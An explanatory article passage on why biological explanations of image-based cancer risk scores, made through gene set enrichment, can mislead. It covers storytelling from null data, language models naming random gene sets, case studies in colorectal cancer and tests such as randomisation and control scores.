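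The next step is to find a supporting paper for each set, which is rarely hard. Venet and colleagues showed that most gene signatures predict outcome in breast cancer whatever their subject, so researchers could publish a link with prognosis for nearly any of them. There is often support in the literature whether a set is more or less active in high-risk tumours. Researchers can explain higher activity of fat metabolism genes by saying that fat fuels rapid growth, and lower activity by saying that the tumour has lost the functions of normal tissue.

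Bayes' rule shows how little such a paper adds. The probability that an explanation is right, given that the researcher found a supporting paper, is

P(right | paper) = P(right) × P(paper | right) / P(paper).

Suppose the explanation has a 30% chance of being right before anyone searches the literature. If a search finds a supporting paper for 95% of right explanations and 90% of wrong ones, finding one raises that chance to only 31%. If a search found a supporting paper for only 10% of wrong explanations, the chance would rise to 80%. A search that also looks for contradicting papers can be more informative, because its result is less predictable.

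### Stories about genes that did nothing

In *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling*, Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues (2012) tested whether a convincing account can come from data with nothing to explain. (The first author is Pavlos Pavlidis, not the Paul Pavlidis who worked with Gillis.) They studied genome scans for natural selection, not gene expression. Researchers use these scans to find stretches of DNA whose variation suggests that a useful mutation spread quickly through a population. They then look up the genes there and, if the genes' functions fit the species' history, take the fit as a sign that the scan worked.

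The team simulated 100 datasets, each with 40 X chromosomes from a fruit fly population that had dropped sharply in size, as European flies had. No mutation in the simulation gave any advantage, so every sign of selection was false. They scanned 10,000 points along the chromosome and kept the top 0.5%, which always produces candidates. They then matched these points to the real genes at the same positions, an average of 43 per dataset, and tested those genes for enrichment.

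Of the 100 datasets, 77 had at least one significant category and 16 had more than ten. The average was 5.2. A scan of 37 real fly lines from North Carolina gave nine, within the range of the simulations. Lists of 50 randomly chosen genes averaged only 0.5 significant categories, so multiple testing alone does not explain the result. The researchers attribute it to false signals clustering along the chromosome, where neighbouring genes often share a function. Long genes are also more likely to contain a candidate point. Genes that rise and fall together cause a similar problem in expression data.

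The team then took the three highest-scoring genes from the first simulated dataset and used published studies to explain why selection had favoured each one. The first gene was less active in starving flies and responded to light, so it might have helped flies from Africa adapt to European days. Little was known about the second, but its protein binds the products of two genes for which other researchers had reported selection. The third responds to infection, and flies in new surroundings encounter new germs. All three explanations are false, even though they cite real findings, because selection had not acted on any gene in the simulation.

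This shows that such an account can be written for false results, but not how often readers would believe one, because the team didn't ask any. The parallel with risk scores is also incomplete, because the simulated flies contained no signal, whereas tumours with high and low scores often do differ in expression. An explanation of a risk score is therefore more likely to go wrong later, by attributing a real difference to the wrong cause. But the central problem is the same in both fields. As Pavlidis and colleagues put it, "A null hypothesis for what 'makes sense' does not exist." Without knowing how often wrong results make sense, nobody can treat a plausible account as evidence that a result is right.

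### Language models that name gene sets

Researchers can now paste a list of genes into a language model and get back a name and an explanation within seconds. This makes it much easier to test how often an interpreter finds biological meaning in random gene lists, because a model can interpret thousands of them.

In an early test of this kind, Hu and colleagues gave five language models 100 gene sets from GO, 100 mixtures in which half the genes were random, and 100 sets of only random genes. They asked for a name, a supporting essay and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and told the models to answer "System of unrelated proteins" with a confidence of zero if they found no common process. GPT-4 gave that answer for 87% of the random sets and named the other 13%. An ordinary over-representation test found at least one significant GO term for 15% of the random sets. Gemini Pro and Mixtral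 Instruct often gave random sets high confidence scores.

GPT-4 was also fairly accurate on real sets. In a larger sample of GO terms, its name was close to the official one or matched a broader term in 73% of cases. Four scientists checked 403 sentences from its essays and could verify 88%. The citations were less reliable. They came from a separate GPT-4 program that searched PubMed for the genes and functions in an essay, then checked whether each paper's title or abstract supported a statement. Of the 489 citations it returned, 22% did not verifiably support the statement. The program also didn't look for papers that contradicted the essay, so it automated the one-sided search that people already do by hand.

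Tan and colleagues got a very different result with GPT-4o. They replaced the genes in 4,146 GO sets with random ones, in steps from none to all, and asked for up to five functions per set. The model's average confidence fell only from 0.75 for the real sets to 0.69 for the fully random ones. At every step, it gave at least 99% of the maximum number of functions. The two studies used different models, but the instructions probably matter too, because asking for up to five functions encourages a model to list five.

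As a remedy, Tan and colleagues propose testing each suggested function statistically, by comparing its description with those of the genes in the list and of all other genes. This test responded much more strongly to the loss of real signal. It passed 83% of the suggested functions for real sets, 43% for half-random sets and 6% for fully random ones.

| Method | Result on random genes |
|---|---|
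| GPT-4, Hu and colleagues | Named 13% of sets |
| Over-representation test, Hu and colleagues | Found a significant term for 15% of sets |
| GPT-4o, Tan and colleagues | Suggested almost five functions per set, with an average confidence of 0.69 |
| Test of GPT-4o's suggestions, Tan and colleagues | Passed 6% of suggested functions |

Another approach is to have the model check its own answer against databases. *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits GPT-4's answer into separate claims, looks up each one and revises the answer. It classified 84% of 15,903 claims as supported and 8% as refuted, and human reviewers agreed with 92% of its decisions in a sample of 132. The names improved only slightly on average. For GO sets, their similarity to the official names rose from 0.689 to 0.705, where 1 means identical. All 1,106 sets in the benchmark had a true name, so the results don't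 show how often GeneAgent would give a name to a random list of genes.

The same study shows that a language model can also correct a misleading set name. Two of its gene lists, from mouse melanoma cells, had the KEGG label "Coronavirus disease 2019". Almost all the genes were for ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins and are on KEGG's map of the disease because the virus interferes with them. Both GPT-4 and GeneAgent named the lists after ribosomes and protein synthesis, which is much more informative to a melanoma researcher than the official label.

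A language model can name a real pathway that the gene list doesn't support. In *PathGround*, Ye (2026) gave 229 artificial gene sets to GPT-4.1 and asked it to name three to five pathways for each from KEGG or Reactome, another pathway database. Of the pathways it named, 96.7% existed, but only 70.8% had at least three genes in the list, Ye's main threshold. The figure would be 84.6% with a threshold of two genes and 49.9% with five. In one case, the list held 15 genes for a central energy pathway and a few for interferon, an immune signal, and GPT-4.1 named "Interferon Signaling" based on two genes.

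Readers could not tell unsupported pathways from supported ones by the wording of the explanations. About 94% of the explanations for unsupported pathways used cautious phrases such as "involved in", compared with 91% for supported ones. Few explicitly claimed that a pathway was active or causal, though the instructions may have encouraged careful phrasing by asking the model to name a pathway only if several genes took part in it. When Ye shuffled the same genes and asked again, GPT-4.1 returned the same pathways only 27% of the time, whereas the result of an over-representation test does not depend on gene order.

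Language models may also favour the explanations that are already most common for risk scores. In Genentech's *Gene-set bias*, models predicted which genes would score highest in laboratory screens. The GPT models named too many cell-cycle genes, and every model named too many disease-associated genes, probably because such genes are common in their training text. Other systems deliberately tailor their answers to the researcher. *Knowledge-guided Contextual Gene Set Analysis Using Large Language Models* describes a system that takes the researcher's aims and the significant pathways, then picks the most representative pathway for those aims. This saves reading, but a researcher who mentions an interest in metabolism is then more likely to get a metabolic explanation.

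In *Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language* (2025), a biologist compared language-model summaries of 25 gene sets with the top ten enrichment results for each. The summary was more informative in 21 cases and equally informative in two. In seven cases it differed from what a human annotator had written, often because it left out a very specific term. This supports using language models to summarise gene sets, but an informative summary can still be wrong about why the genes differ.

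These tests of gene set naming used models from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better. On a related task, *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about invented microbial species and allowed them to answer "NA". The rate of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama model, so some models can decline to answer when the prompt allows it. A researcher can test a given model and prompt by submitting random gene lists of the same size as the real one.

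However, better recall would not be enough to explain a risk score. In *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro reproduced the core metabolic reactions of a gut bacterium well, but those reactions were not enough to predict what the bacterium could grow on. A model that names gene sets has even less information, because it is given a list of genes and not the patients, the slides or the network that scored them. In the pinkness example, a perfect language model would correctly recognise the genes as a response to low oxygen. It would still be wrong if it then wrote that the risk score detects oxygen-starved tumours, and no gene database contains the information needed to find that error.

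### Interpretation as a source of hypotheses

Interpreting results in hindsight is still a legitimate way to find hypotheses, and an unexpected list of gene sets is a reasonable place to start. Subramanian and colleagues designed GSEA for this purpose, and Haynes and colleagues recommend drawing hypotheses from data to counter the habit of studying the same genes. Language models can also help. Hu and colleagues describe a group of 13 proteins for which enrichment analysis had found only a term that shared a single gene with the group. GPT-4 generated the hypothesis that most of these proteins sort and transport material inside the cell, which a laboratory could test.

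A hypothesis formed after seeing the data is no less likely to be true, and researchers can test it just as well in new patients, but the original data are weaker evidence for it. If a researcher chose "EMT" because EMT genes differed in one cohort, that difference can't also confirm the choice. Psychologists call it HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known") when a paper presents such a hypothesis as if it had come before the data.

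Pavlidis and colleagues are less tolerant of explanations made in hindsight. They want biologists to abandon "result-selling narratives", and they think searching the literature is worth the time only once researchers are convinced that the result is not an artefact. For risk scores this is a good order of work, since checking the hospital, tumour purity and tumour size is often quicker than reading 50 papers about a pathway. It is too strict as a general rule, because a possible explanation can suggest which artefact to look for. For example, someone who knows that fibroblasts express EMT genes will think to measure the connective tissue.

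Labelling speculation helps only if readers can see which sentences are guesses, and they can't see that from "Further research is needed" at the end of a paper. Instead of "The model detects EMT, which drives metastasis", a more useful account of the same data might read: "Of 140 significant sets, we chose to discuss three because they relate to connective tissue. EMT genes had higher expression in the high-risk group. More fibroblasts or more mobile cancer cells could explain this, and we have not tested which."

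## Two explanations of image-based risk scores in colorectal cancer

Researchers have explained slide-based risk scores for colorectal cancer in two ways. Some run an enrichment analysis on the risk groups. Others look for tissue features that a pathologist can see, then measure how closely the score follows them. TDAM-CRC, the model from which Wang and colleagues derived a list of candidate drugs in November 2025, is an example of the first approach.

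### How TDAM-CRC scored its patients

TDAM-CRC turns each tile of a slide into 512 numbers, combines the tiles, and estimates the patient's chance of surviving each of four successive periods. The risk score is the negative of the sum of these chances. A patient with chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 scores −3.0, while one with chances of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 scores −1.3. This higher score means a worse expected outcome.

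The team trained the model on 581 TCGA patients with five-fold cross-validation, and its C-index in the left-out patients averaged 0.747. This is probably slightly too high, because in each round the team kept the version of the model that did best on those same patients. They then tested the model on 1,031 patients from Zhongnan Hospital in Wuhan.

| | TCGA | Zhongnan Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year AUC of the risk score | 0.917 | 0.741 |
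| Five-year AUC of cancer stage | 0.763 | 0.662 |
| C-index of risk score, age and stage combined | 0.929 | 0.736 |
| Low-risk patients alive, average over the fifth year | 98% | 91% |
| High-risk patients alive, average over the fifth year | 40% | 75% |

The last two rows follow from the average number of months each group survived within the first four and the first five years. In TCGA, for example, the low-risk group survived an average of 47.7 of the first 48 months and 59.4 of the first 60, which leaves an average of 11.7 of the 12 months in the fifth year.

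The methods don't state whether the TCGA scores were held-out, but the figures suggest they weren't. Adding age and stage to a score with a C-index of 0.747 would not normally raise the C-index to 0.929 in the same patients. Part of the drop in Wuhan may have another cause, since stage also predicted five-year survival less well there, but a difference between hospitals can't explain the gap within TCGA. If one of the five cross-validation models scored all 581 patients, about 465 of them had been in its training data.

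The TCGA risk groups may therefore partly reflect which patients died, which is the training-set leakage described earlier. The team could compare gene expression only in these groups, because the Wuhan patients had slides and follow-up but no RNA data. The biological explanation has therefore not been tested in an external cohort.

### Liver genes in bowel tumours

RNA data were available for 570 of the TCGA patients, 285 in each risk group. Wang and colleagues counted a gene as differently expressed if its average expression was at least 41% higher in one group than in the other, with a false discovery rate below 0.05. Expression was higher in the high-risk group for 417 genes and lower for 76. They corrected for differences between TCGA's colon and rectal datasets but mention no adjustment for age, stage, tumour purity or hospital in this comparison.

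Some of the genes with the most strongly raised expression are surprising in a bowel tumour. Expression of HBZ, a haemoglobin gene normally active in embryos, was 6.6 times as high in the high-risk group. Expression of ALB, the gene for albumin, a blood protein made by the liver, was 5.4 times as high. The list also includes genes for clotting factors and for apolipoproteins, which carry fat in the blood.

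GSEA linked the high-risk group to gene sets for liver and fetal tissue, blood coagulation, the metabolism of heme (the iron-containing part of haemoglobin), and KLF1, a protein that guides the development of red blood cells. Over-representation tests added gene sets for lipid metabolism and hormone secretion, among others.

Many of these results depend on the same genes. The most significant GO process, the remodelling of one type of fat-carrying particle, has six genes. Five of them differed between the groups, and all five are apolipoprotein genes. More than a dozen other significant processes, including "cholesterol efflux" and "triglyceride catabolic process", depend largely on the same five genes and another apolipoprotein gene, APOB. The liver is a major source of apolipoproteins and makes most clotting factors. The lipid, coagulation and liver results could therefore all come from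 one group of liver genes.

Wang and colleagues interpret the results as metabolic reprogramming, in which cancer cells change how they use fuel. They write that high-risk colorectal cancer "reshapes key metabolic and signaling pathways to gain survival and proliferative advantages". But apolipoproteins carry fat through the blood, so more of their RNA in a tumour sample doesn't show that cancer cells burn or make more fat.

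To explain the liver gene sets, the team notes that colorectal cancer spreads to the liver more often than to any other organ. But a metastasis in the liver doesn't put liver RNA into a sample from the bowel. Their other suggestion, that cancer cells switch fetal genes back on, is more plausible. AFP, a gene typical of the fetal liver, was among the raised genes. Testing this suggestion would require checking whether the cancer cells themselves produce the RNA.

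The discussion also describes the cAMP signalling pathway as enriched and cites papers linking it to tumour growth, but the pathway's false discovery rate was 0.225, well above the study's limit of 0.05. Only four KEGG pathways met that limit, and the discussion omits one of them, "Alcoholism". Seven of that pathway's 13 differing genes encode histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, so leaving it out was sensible. But the selection shows that both plausibility and statistics influenced the account, which is the same problem as with selective citation.

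### T cells that fit either story

Wang and colleagues used seven programs to estimate the amounts of different immune cells from bulk gene expression. The high-risk group had higher scores for CD8 T cells, which can kill cancer cells, but lower scores for several kinds of dendritic cell, which help to start immune responses. They suggest that the CD8 T cells might be exhausted, meaning that they have lost much of their function after long exposure to the tumour. In the abstract, they describe the surroundings of high-risk tumours simply as immunosuppressive.

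The T cells may be exhausted, but a score for the amount of CD8 T cells doesn't measure whether they work. The evidence from the tumours' DNA is also ambiguous. High-risk tumours more often had extra copies of CD274, the gene for PD-L1, a protein that restrains T cells. The discussion takes this as a sign that the tumours may escape the immune system and that these patients may respond better to drugs that block the PD-1/PD-L1 interaction. However, high-risk tumours had also lost copies of CD274 more often, which the discussion doesn't mention. Both gains and losses would be more common if high-risk tumours simply had less stable chromosomes.

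A second slide-based score gave the opposite result for CD8 T cells. *End-to-end prognostication in colorectal cancer by deep learning* (Jiang, Hoffmeister and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on German patients and used it to score 565 patients from TCGA, none of whom were used in training. The C-index for overall survival was 0.64. CD8 T cells made up a larger proportion of immune cells in the low-risk group, and the paper attributed that group's better prognosis to stronger immunity against the tumour.

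The two teams used different models and partly different programs to estimate immune cells, so both findings could be real. But if more CD8 T cells in high-risk tumours can indicate exhaustion and fewer can indicate weak immunity, either finding fits a poor prognosis, and neither is strong evidence for its explanation.

The gene sets differed too. Jiang and colleagues found 113 differing genes. Their enriched sets included oxidative phosphorylation, muscle development, EMT and targets of E2F, a family of proteins that control cell division. They concluded that the cell cycle might be crucial to prognosis and suggested targeting it with drugs. They, too, moved from a difference claim to a mechanism claim without an experiment. So two scores that predict survival from slides of largely the same patients received quite different biological explanations.

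### The MRPL37 gene

Wang and colleagues also looked for a single gene that connects the model to prognosis. From the 512 numbers that describe each tile, they selected 28 that together tracked the risk score. They then selected genes whose expression predicted survival in TCGA and drew a network linking each gene to the image features it correlated with. The most central gene was MRPL37, which encodes part of the protein-making machinery in mitochondria. Centrality here means that a gene correlates with features that correlate with many other genes, so a central gene need not control anything.

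The team reports that high MRPL37 expression predicted longer survival in the TCGA patients, and calls this validation. But a gene could enter the network only if it predicted survival in those same patients with a p-value below 0.01, so the result was close to guaranteed. MRPL37 is also missing from the list of 493 genes that differed between the risk groups. Three related genes, MRPL2, MRPL38 and MRPS24, are on the list, but their expression was higher in the high-risk group, the opposite of what would be expected if this gene family were protective.

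The proposed reason for MRPL37's high expression is equally uncertain. Methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA, often reduces a gene's activity when it occurs at the promoter, the stretch where copying into RNA begins. In bulk tissue from TCGA, the MRPL37 promoter was less methylated in tumours than in neighbouring normal tissue, and the abstract attributes the gene's high expression to this difference. In single-cell data, however, the promoter was more methylated in cancer cells than in normal lining cells. The paper reports both results but discusses only the first. Differences in the mix of cells between tumour and normal tissue could explain the conflict. In any case, comparing tumours with normal tissue can't show why some tumours express more MRPL37 than others.

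The list of candidate drugs has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues searched a database of drug effects for compounds that might reverse the high-risk pattern, using the 150 most raised and 150 most lowered genes. Only 76 lowered genes had met the study's threshold, so about half of the 150 used in the search fell short of it. They acknowledge that the pathways and the role of MRPL37 need laboratory experiments.

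### Other explanations for the liver and blood genes

The study didn't test alternatives to metabolic reprogramming, but its published tables allow a rough check of several.

| Possible explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| More blood in the high-risk samples | HBA1, active in adult red blood cells, is raised | HBB, its partner in adult haemoglobin, is not on the list |
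| Liver tissue or liver-like cancer cells in a few samples | ALB, APOB and several clotting genes are raised | The liver genes ORM1, TAT and UGT2B4 are lowered |
| More advanced cancers | The high-risk group has more stage T4 tumours and metastases | The imbalance is too small to explain the largest differences |
| Fat next to the tumour | Other slide-based scores follow this feature | LEP, a gene typical of fat cells, is lowered |
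| Different hospitals | Clinical records are much more complete for one group on some items | None reported |

A few unusual samples could have a large effect on the group averages because many of the surprising genes have very low counts. HBZ averaged only 1.5 RNA reads per sample. Suppose a gene averages 0.4 reads in both groups, and three of the 285 high-risk samples each contain 250 extra reads. The high-risk average rises to 3.0, more than seven times the low-risk average, although the other 282 high-risk tumours are no different. The team's program can correct some extreme counts, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A plot of ALB and HBZ in each patient would show whether the difference is widespread.

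We can calculate the largest difference in average gene activity that stage could produce between the two groups. Among patients with a recorded status, 15% of the high-risk group and 9% of the low-risk group had metastases. Even a gene active only in metastatic cancers, and equally active in all of them, would be only 1.7 times as active on average in the high-risk group (15/9). Stage T4 tumours, which have grown through the bowel's outer surface or into neighbouring organs, made up 12% and 5.7%, which gives a limit of about 2.2. Neither imbalance alone can explain a 5.4-fold difference in ALB. But many of the 417 raised genes differ by less than 1.7-fold, and stage could account for some of those.

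The clinical records suggest that the hospital may affect the risk score. Test results for microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, were recorded for 166 of 285 high-risk patients but only 83 of 285 low-risk patients. Chance would produce such a gap less than once in a billion times. Similarly, whether the tumour had invaded lymph vessels was recorded for 155 high-risk patients and 75 low-risk patients. A tumour's biology is unlikely to determine whether someone filled in these fields. More likely, the two groups came from different hospitals or periods, and their tissue may also have been handled differently.

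The study therefore supports a difference claim about these TCGA patients but doesn't show where the difference came from. Its heatmaps come closest to supporting a model claim. In high-risk slides, the team found that the model gave high attention to the tumour's invading edge and to clusters of poorly differentiated cells, which no longer form the glands of normal bowel lining. But the paper illustrates this with one patient from each risk group and doesn't measure how much these features affect the score.

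### Explaining a score by what is on the slide

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, did measure such features. They trained a network on slides from the Medical University of Graz to predict death from stage II and III colorectal cancer. Its five-year AUC was 0.698 in 1,239 held-out patients and 0.686 in another 738 patients the hospital treated later.

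The researchers first tried to explain the score with standard clinical information, such as age, tumour grade, depth of invasion and spread to lymph nodes. Together these explained only 18% of the variance in the scores. They then used a separate network, built to measure how similar images look, to sort tiles into 200 clusters. For each patient, they measured how much of the tumour belonged to each cluster and used these amounts in a regression to predict the risk score.

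The 200 clusters explained 73% of the variance in the first group of patients and 80% in the second. With so many variables, a regression can fit well by chance. In 738 patients, 200 random variables would explain about 27% of the variance (200/737). Wulczyn and colleagues used an adjusted figure that corrects for this, so overfitting is unlikely to explain their result. Ten selected clusters alone explained 57% and 61%.

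Three pathologists described the ten clusters after looking at sample tiles. The network gave the highest average score, 2.76, to a cluster showing small groups of moderately to poorly differentiated cancer cells next to fat. The next-highest cluster averaged 0.97, and ordinary areas of cancer that pathologists had marked averaged −0.46.

For this network, tile scores are more informative than a heatmap. It averages the features of all the tiles it receives, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of those averages. The patient's score S is therefore the average of the n tile scores sᵢ:

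S = (1/n) Σ sᵢ.

If 10% of a tumour's tiles changed from ordinary cancer to cancer cells next to fat, the patient's score would rise by 0.1 × (2.76 + 0.46), or about 0.32. This calculation would not be valid in a network like TDAM-CRC, where the effect of one tile depends on the others.

This is good evidence for a model claim, namely that the score rises when a slide contains more of this tissue. It doesn't show whether the network responds to the fat in the tile, the small groups of cells, or both together. Changing one while keeping the other constant would help to tell.

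Pathologists described one of the ten clusters as "out of focus regions" of mostly low-grade tumour. Its tiles had an average score of −0.86, which could be due to either the low-grade tumour or the blur. If the blur lowered the score, a badly focused scan could make a patient appear to be at lower risk. Gene set enrichment would be very unlikely to reveal this possible fault, because focus is a property of the image, not the tumour.

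Three researchers and two pathologists recognised the fat feature reliably, with individual accuracies of 87.0% to 95.5% on a test of 200 tiles. The amount of the feature alone also predicted survival, with five-year AUCs of 0.661 and 0.682, not far below the full network's. A pathologist could therefore look for the feature without the network, but the study measured its amount with software and didn't test whether pathologists could measure it for a whole patient.

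### The same feature in a different model

Wulczyn and colleagues had slides from only one institution. Reitsam and colleagues later examined the scores from Jiang and colleagues' model, which had a different design and different training patients. Their study included over 4,000 patients in four cohorts from Germany, Australia and the United States. The model had been trained or tuned on most patients in the largest cohort, but the other three cohorts were external.

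Established groupings of colorectal tumours by gene expression were not associated with this score, and adding two of them to it didn't improve the prediction of disease progression. Jiang and colleagues had already found 113 genes whose expression differed between the risk groups, but a broad classification can miss such differences. The score was also linked to some features of the tumours' DNA. For example, colon and rectal cancers with unstable chromosomes had higher scores than colon cancers with stable genomes.

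The associations with visible features were much clearer. Pathologists reviewed the 20 highest-scoring and 20 lowest-scoring tumours in each cohort, 160 in total. The high-scoring tumours were far more likely to be poorly differentiated and to have cancer cells directly touching fat cells at the invading edge. They also showed more tumour budding, in which single cancer cells or small clusters break away from the main tumour (p < 0.0001 for all three features). Comparing only the extremes makes these differences look larger than they are among typical patients, and the methods section doesn't specify whether the reviewers knew the scores.

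A regression in 349 patients gives a better idea of the fat feature's importance because it wasn't limited to extreme scores. After adjustment for depth of invasion and spread to lymph nodes, contact with fat multiplied the odds of being in the high-risk group by 8.44 (95% confidence interval 4.46 to 17.2). If half of the patients without fat contact were high-risk, about 89% of otherwise similar patients with fat contact would be. In a second regression, the same three variables explained 29.6% of the variance in the score. Wulczyn and colleagues' 200 clusters explained much more, but three yes-or-no variables contain far less information about a slide.

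The abstract lists the percentage of dead tissue among the features associated with the score, but the p-value for this association rose from 0.038 to 0.150 after correction for multiple testing. Budding may matter less than the review suggests. In the Graz study, tiles with budding around the tumour had an average score of 0.10, compared with 2.76 for those with cancer cells next to fat. The models may differ, or budding may often occur in the same tumours as contact with fat.

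Reitsam and colleagues give weaker evidence for a claim about the model than Wulczyn and colleagues, because they compared patients' overall scores with features and didn't measure what each feature contributed. They also knew what to look for, because they had already studied contact with fat as a marker of poor prognosis. But the Graz team had found almost the same feature without searching for it, and Jiang and colleagues' heatmaps had also highlighted cancer growing into fat. A peculiarity of one hospital or one network is unlikely to explain all of these results.

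Slide measurements can also help interpret an enrichment result. EMT enrichment can come from a larger share of fibroblasts instead of mobile cancer cells. Jiang and colleagues' high-risk group had higher expression of EMT gene sets. However, Reitsam and colleagues found no significant correlation between the score and the percentage of connective tissue in 107 tumours from Düsseldorf, and FAP, a gene typical of activated fibroblasts, had lower expression in the high-risk group. Both results make extra fibroblasts a less likely explanation for this score, but they don't exclude it, because 107 tumours are too few to rule out a weak correlation and the expression data came from other patients.

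The study then used a program trained on cell lines to predict the tumours' drug responses from their gene expression. The program predicted that high-risk tumours would resist oxaliplatin and fluorouracil, two common treatments for colorectal cancer. The analysis did not include patients' actual responses, and the researchers say the predictions still need clinical validation.

### Why contact with fat might matter

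Knowing that a model responds to cancer cells next to fat doesn't explain why patients with this feature die sooner. The most obvious possible explanation is that their tumours have grown deeper, since fat lies mostly outside the bowel's muscle wall and a tumour usually has to grow further to touch it. But the amount of the feature still predicted survival among patients whose tumours were all in the same depth category, T3. This makes depth a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because T3 covers a range of depths.

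Wulczyn and colleagues discuss other possibilities. The feature might reflect obesity or inflammatory bowel disease, both of which can increase the fat in the bowel wall. It might be a sign of tumours that spread into their surroundings in small groups instead of advancing along a smooth edge. Or fat cells might help the cancer to grow, as researchers have described in other cancers. Only this last possibility, which none of the studies tested, would make contact with fat a cause of the worse outcome.

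The published data don't support combining the two kinds of explanation into one story, in which high-risk tumours invade fat, feed on it and therefore show enrichment for lipid metabolism. The lipid enrichment was found in TDAM-CRC's risk groups and depends mainly on apolipoprotein genes, while the clearest evidence about fat comes from two other models. Expression of the fat-cell gene LEP, which should rise with more fat in the samples, was about 43% lower in TDAM-CRC's high-risk group than in its low-risk group.

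## Tests a biological explanation should pass

Testing a difference claim requires new patients, testing a model claim requires mostly computing time, and testing a mechanism claim requires laboratory experiments. Passing a test for one claim is little evidence for the others, and a true explanation can still fail a test.

### Testing the difference claim

The easiest safeguard is to name the gene sets, and the direction in which they should differ, before looking at the expression data. This stops the researcher from choosing convenient sets afterwards. Testing only a few named sets also makes smaller differences detectable, because the correction for multiple testing is milder. With 100 patients in each risk group, a set's average activity has to differ by about 0.36 standard deviations to be significant if five sets are tested, and by about 0.63 if 5,000 are tested.

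The gene sets to test can come from an earlier study. Jiang and colleagues found EMT genes and E2F targets enriched in the high-risk group of their slide-based score, so a team with another colorectal cohort could write down those two sets before looking at its RNA data.

The scores should be held-out, meaning that each tumour is scored by a model that was not trained on it. Cross-validation can provide these scores with a few extra training runs. If a difference disappears when held-out scores replace training scores, it probably came from memorised outcomes.

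Replication is harder because it requires a second cohort with both slides and RNA from the same tumours. Many cohorts, including TDAM-CRC's patients from Wuhan, have only one of the two.

A replication may fail because the first result was luck or came from a peculiarity of the first hospital. The second cohort may also be too small. If a gene set's activity truly correlates with the score at 0.2, a cohort of 100 patients has only a 51% chance of showing this at p < 0.05, while a cohort of 200 has an 81% chance. Or the score may not work in the new patients, as happened when Grisi and colleagues tried their single-hospital model in Brazil. The researcher should check the score's accuracy first, because they can't learn anything about the biology of high-risk tumours from the absence of a gene difference in a cohort where the score doesn't work.

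### Explanations that survive randomisation

Machine-learning researchers have developed a useful check for the model claim, which is to destroy what a model has learned and see whether its explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) applied this check to methods that colour each pixel of an image by its supposed contribution to a prediction.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran two tests on methods that map which parts of an image influence a network's output. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back. The second shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, although it could only guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps after the weights were randomised. Their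 maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests.

Some problems were hard to see by eye. With a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the team had randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the prediction, no longer matched the original map.

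*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument to other kinds of explanation. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions shown, because the analysis did not correct for multiple testing.

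A correction removes that error, but the 2025 paper also describes cases where it wouldn't help. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise the sentiment of film reviews from the inner layers of BERT, a language model. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In another experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a model's representation of their names. The representations explained about 45% of the variation before any layer had processed them, so much of what looked like the model's knowledge was already in its input.

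The same can happen with slides. Suppose the amount of connective tissue accounts for 20% of the variation between slide summaries. A score that weights the summary's features at random will typically correlate with connective tissue at about 0.45 (√0.20), positively or negatively. If the activity of an EMT gene set correlates with connective tissue at 0.7, it will correlate with the random score at about 0.31. In 400 patients, that gives a p-value far below one in a million, even though the score's weights were chosen without any survival data.

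### Control scores

A control score is another score for the same patients, built so that the explanation being tested should not, or need not, apply to it. If the control score shows the same enrichment, the enrichment is not specific to the model. The procedure below uses an invented colorectal cohort of 400 patients from several hospitals, all with slides and RNA data.

1. Name the gene sets and choose a measure of association. Here the sets are for the cell cycle, EMT and fat cells, and the measure is the strength of the correlation between the score and the set's activity, ignoring its sign.
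2. Train the model with cross-validation and compute the three correlations from the held-out scores.
3. Shuffle the outcomes among patients of the same hospital, keeping each survival time together with the record of whether the patient died. Retrain the model with the same settings, then compute new held-out scores and correlations. Do this 99 times.
4. For each gene set, count the shuffled runs whose correlation is at least as strong as the real one. If there are k of them, p = (1 + k) / (99 + 1).
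5. Fit a score to stage and grade alone, and compute its correlations with the gene sets.
6. Train a model of a different design that predicts outcomes about equally well, and compute its correlations too.

The formula in step 4 is the one that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for comparing a model with randomised versions. Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false-positive rate at or below the stated level for any number of runs. The invented results are:

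| Gene set | Model | Shuffled runs at least as strong | p-value | Stage and grade | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell cycle | 0.30 | 0 of 99 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| EMT | 0.33 | 30 of 99 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Fat cells | 0.28 | 0 of 99 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

EMT has the strongest correlation with the model's score, but it is the weakest explanation of the three. Scores from models trained on shuffled outcomes often correlate with EMT just as strongly, and the second model predicts survival equally well although its score barely correlates with EMT. The correlation is therefore no evidence that the first model learned to use EMT to predict survival. The first model may still respond to connective tissue, as may the models trained on shuffled outcomes.

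The cell cycle passes the shuffling test, so its link with the model's score depends on the real outcomes. But the control score, made from stage and grade, correlates with the cell cycle more strongly (0.42) than the model's score does (0.30). If the control score correlates with the model's score at 0.7, stage and grade alone could produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.42 = 0.29, which is almost all of the 0.30. The model's score may reflect cell division, or it may reflect other features of advanced tumours.

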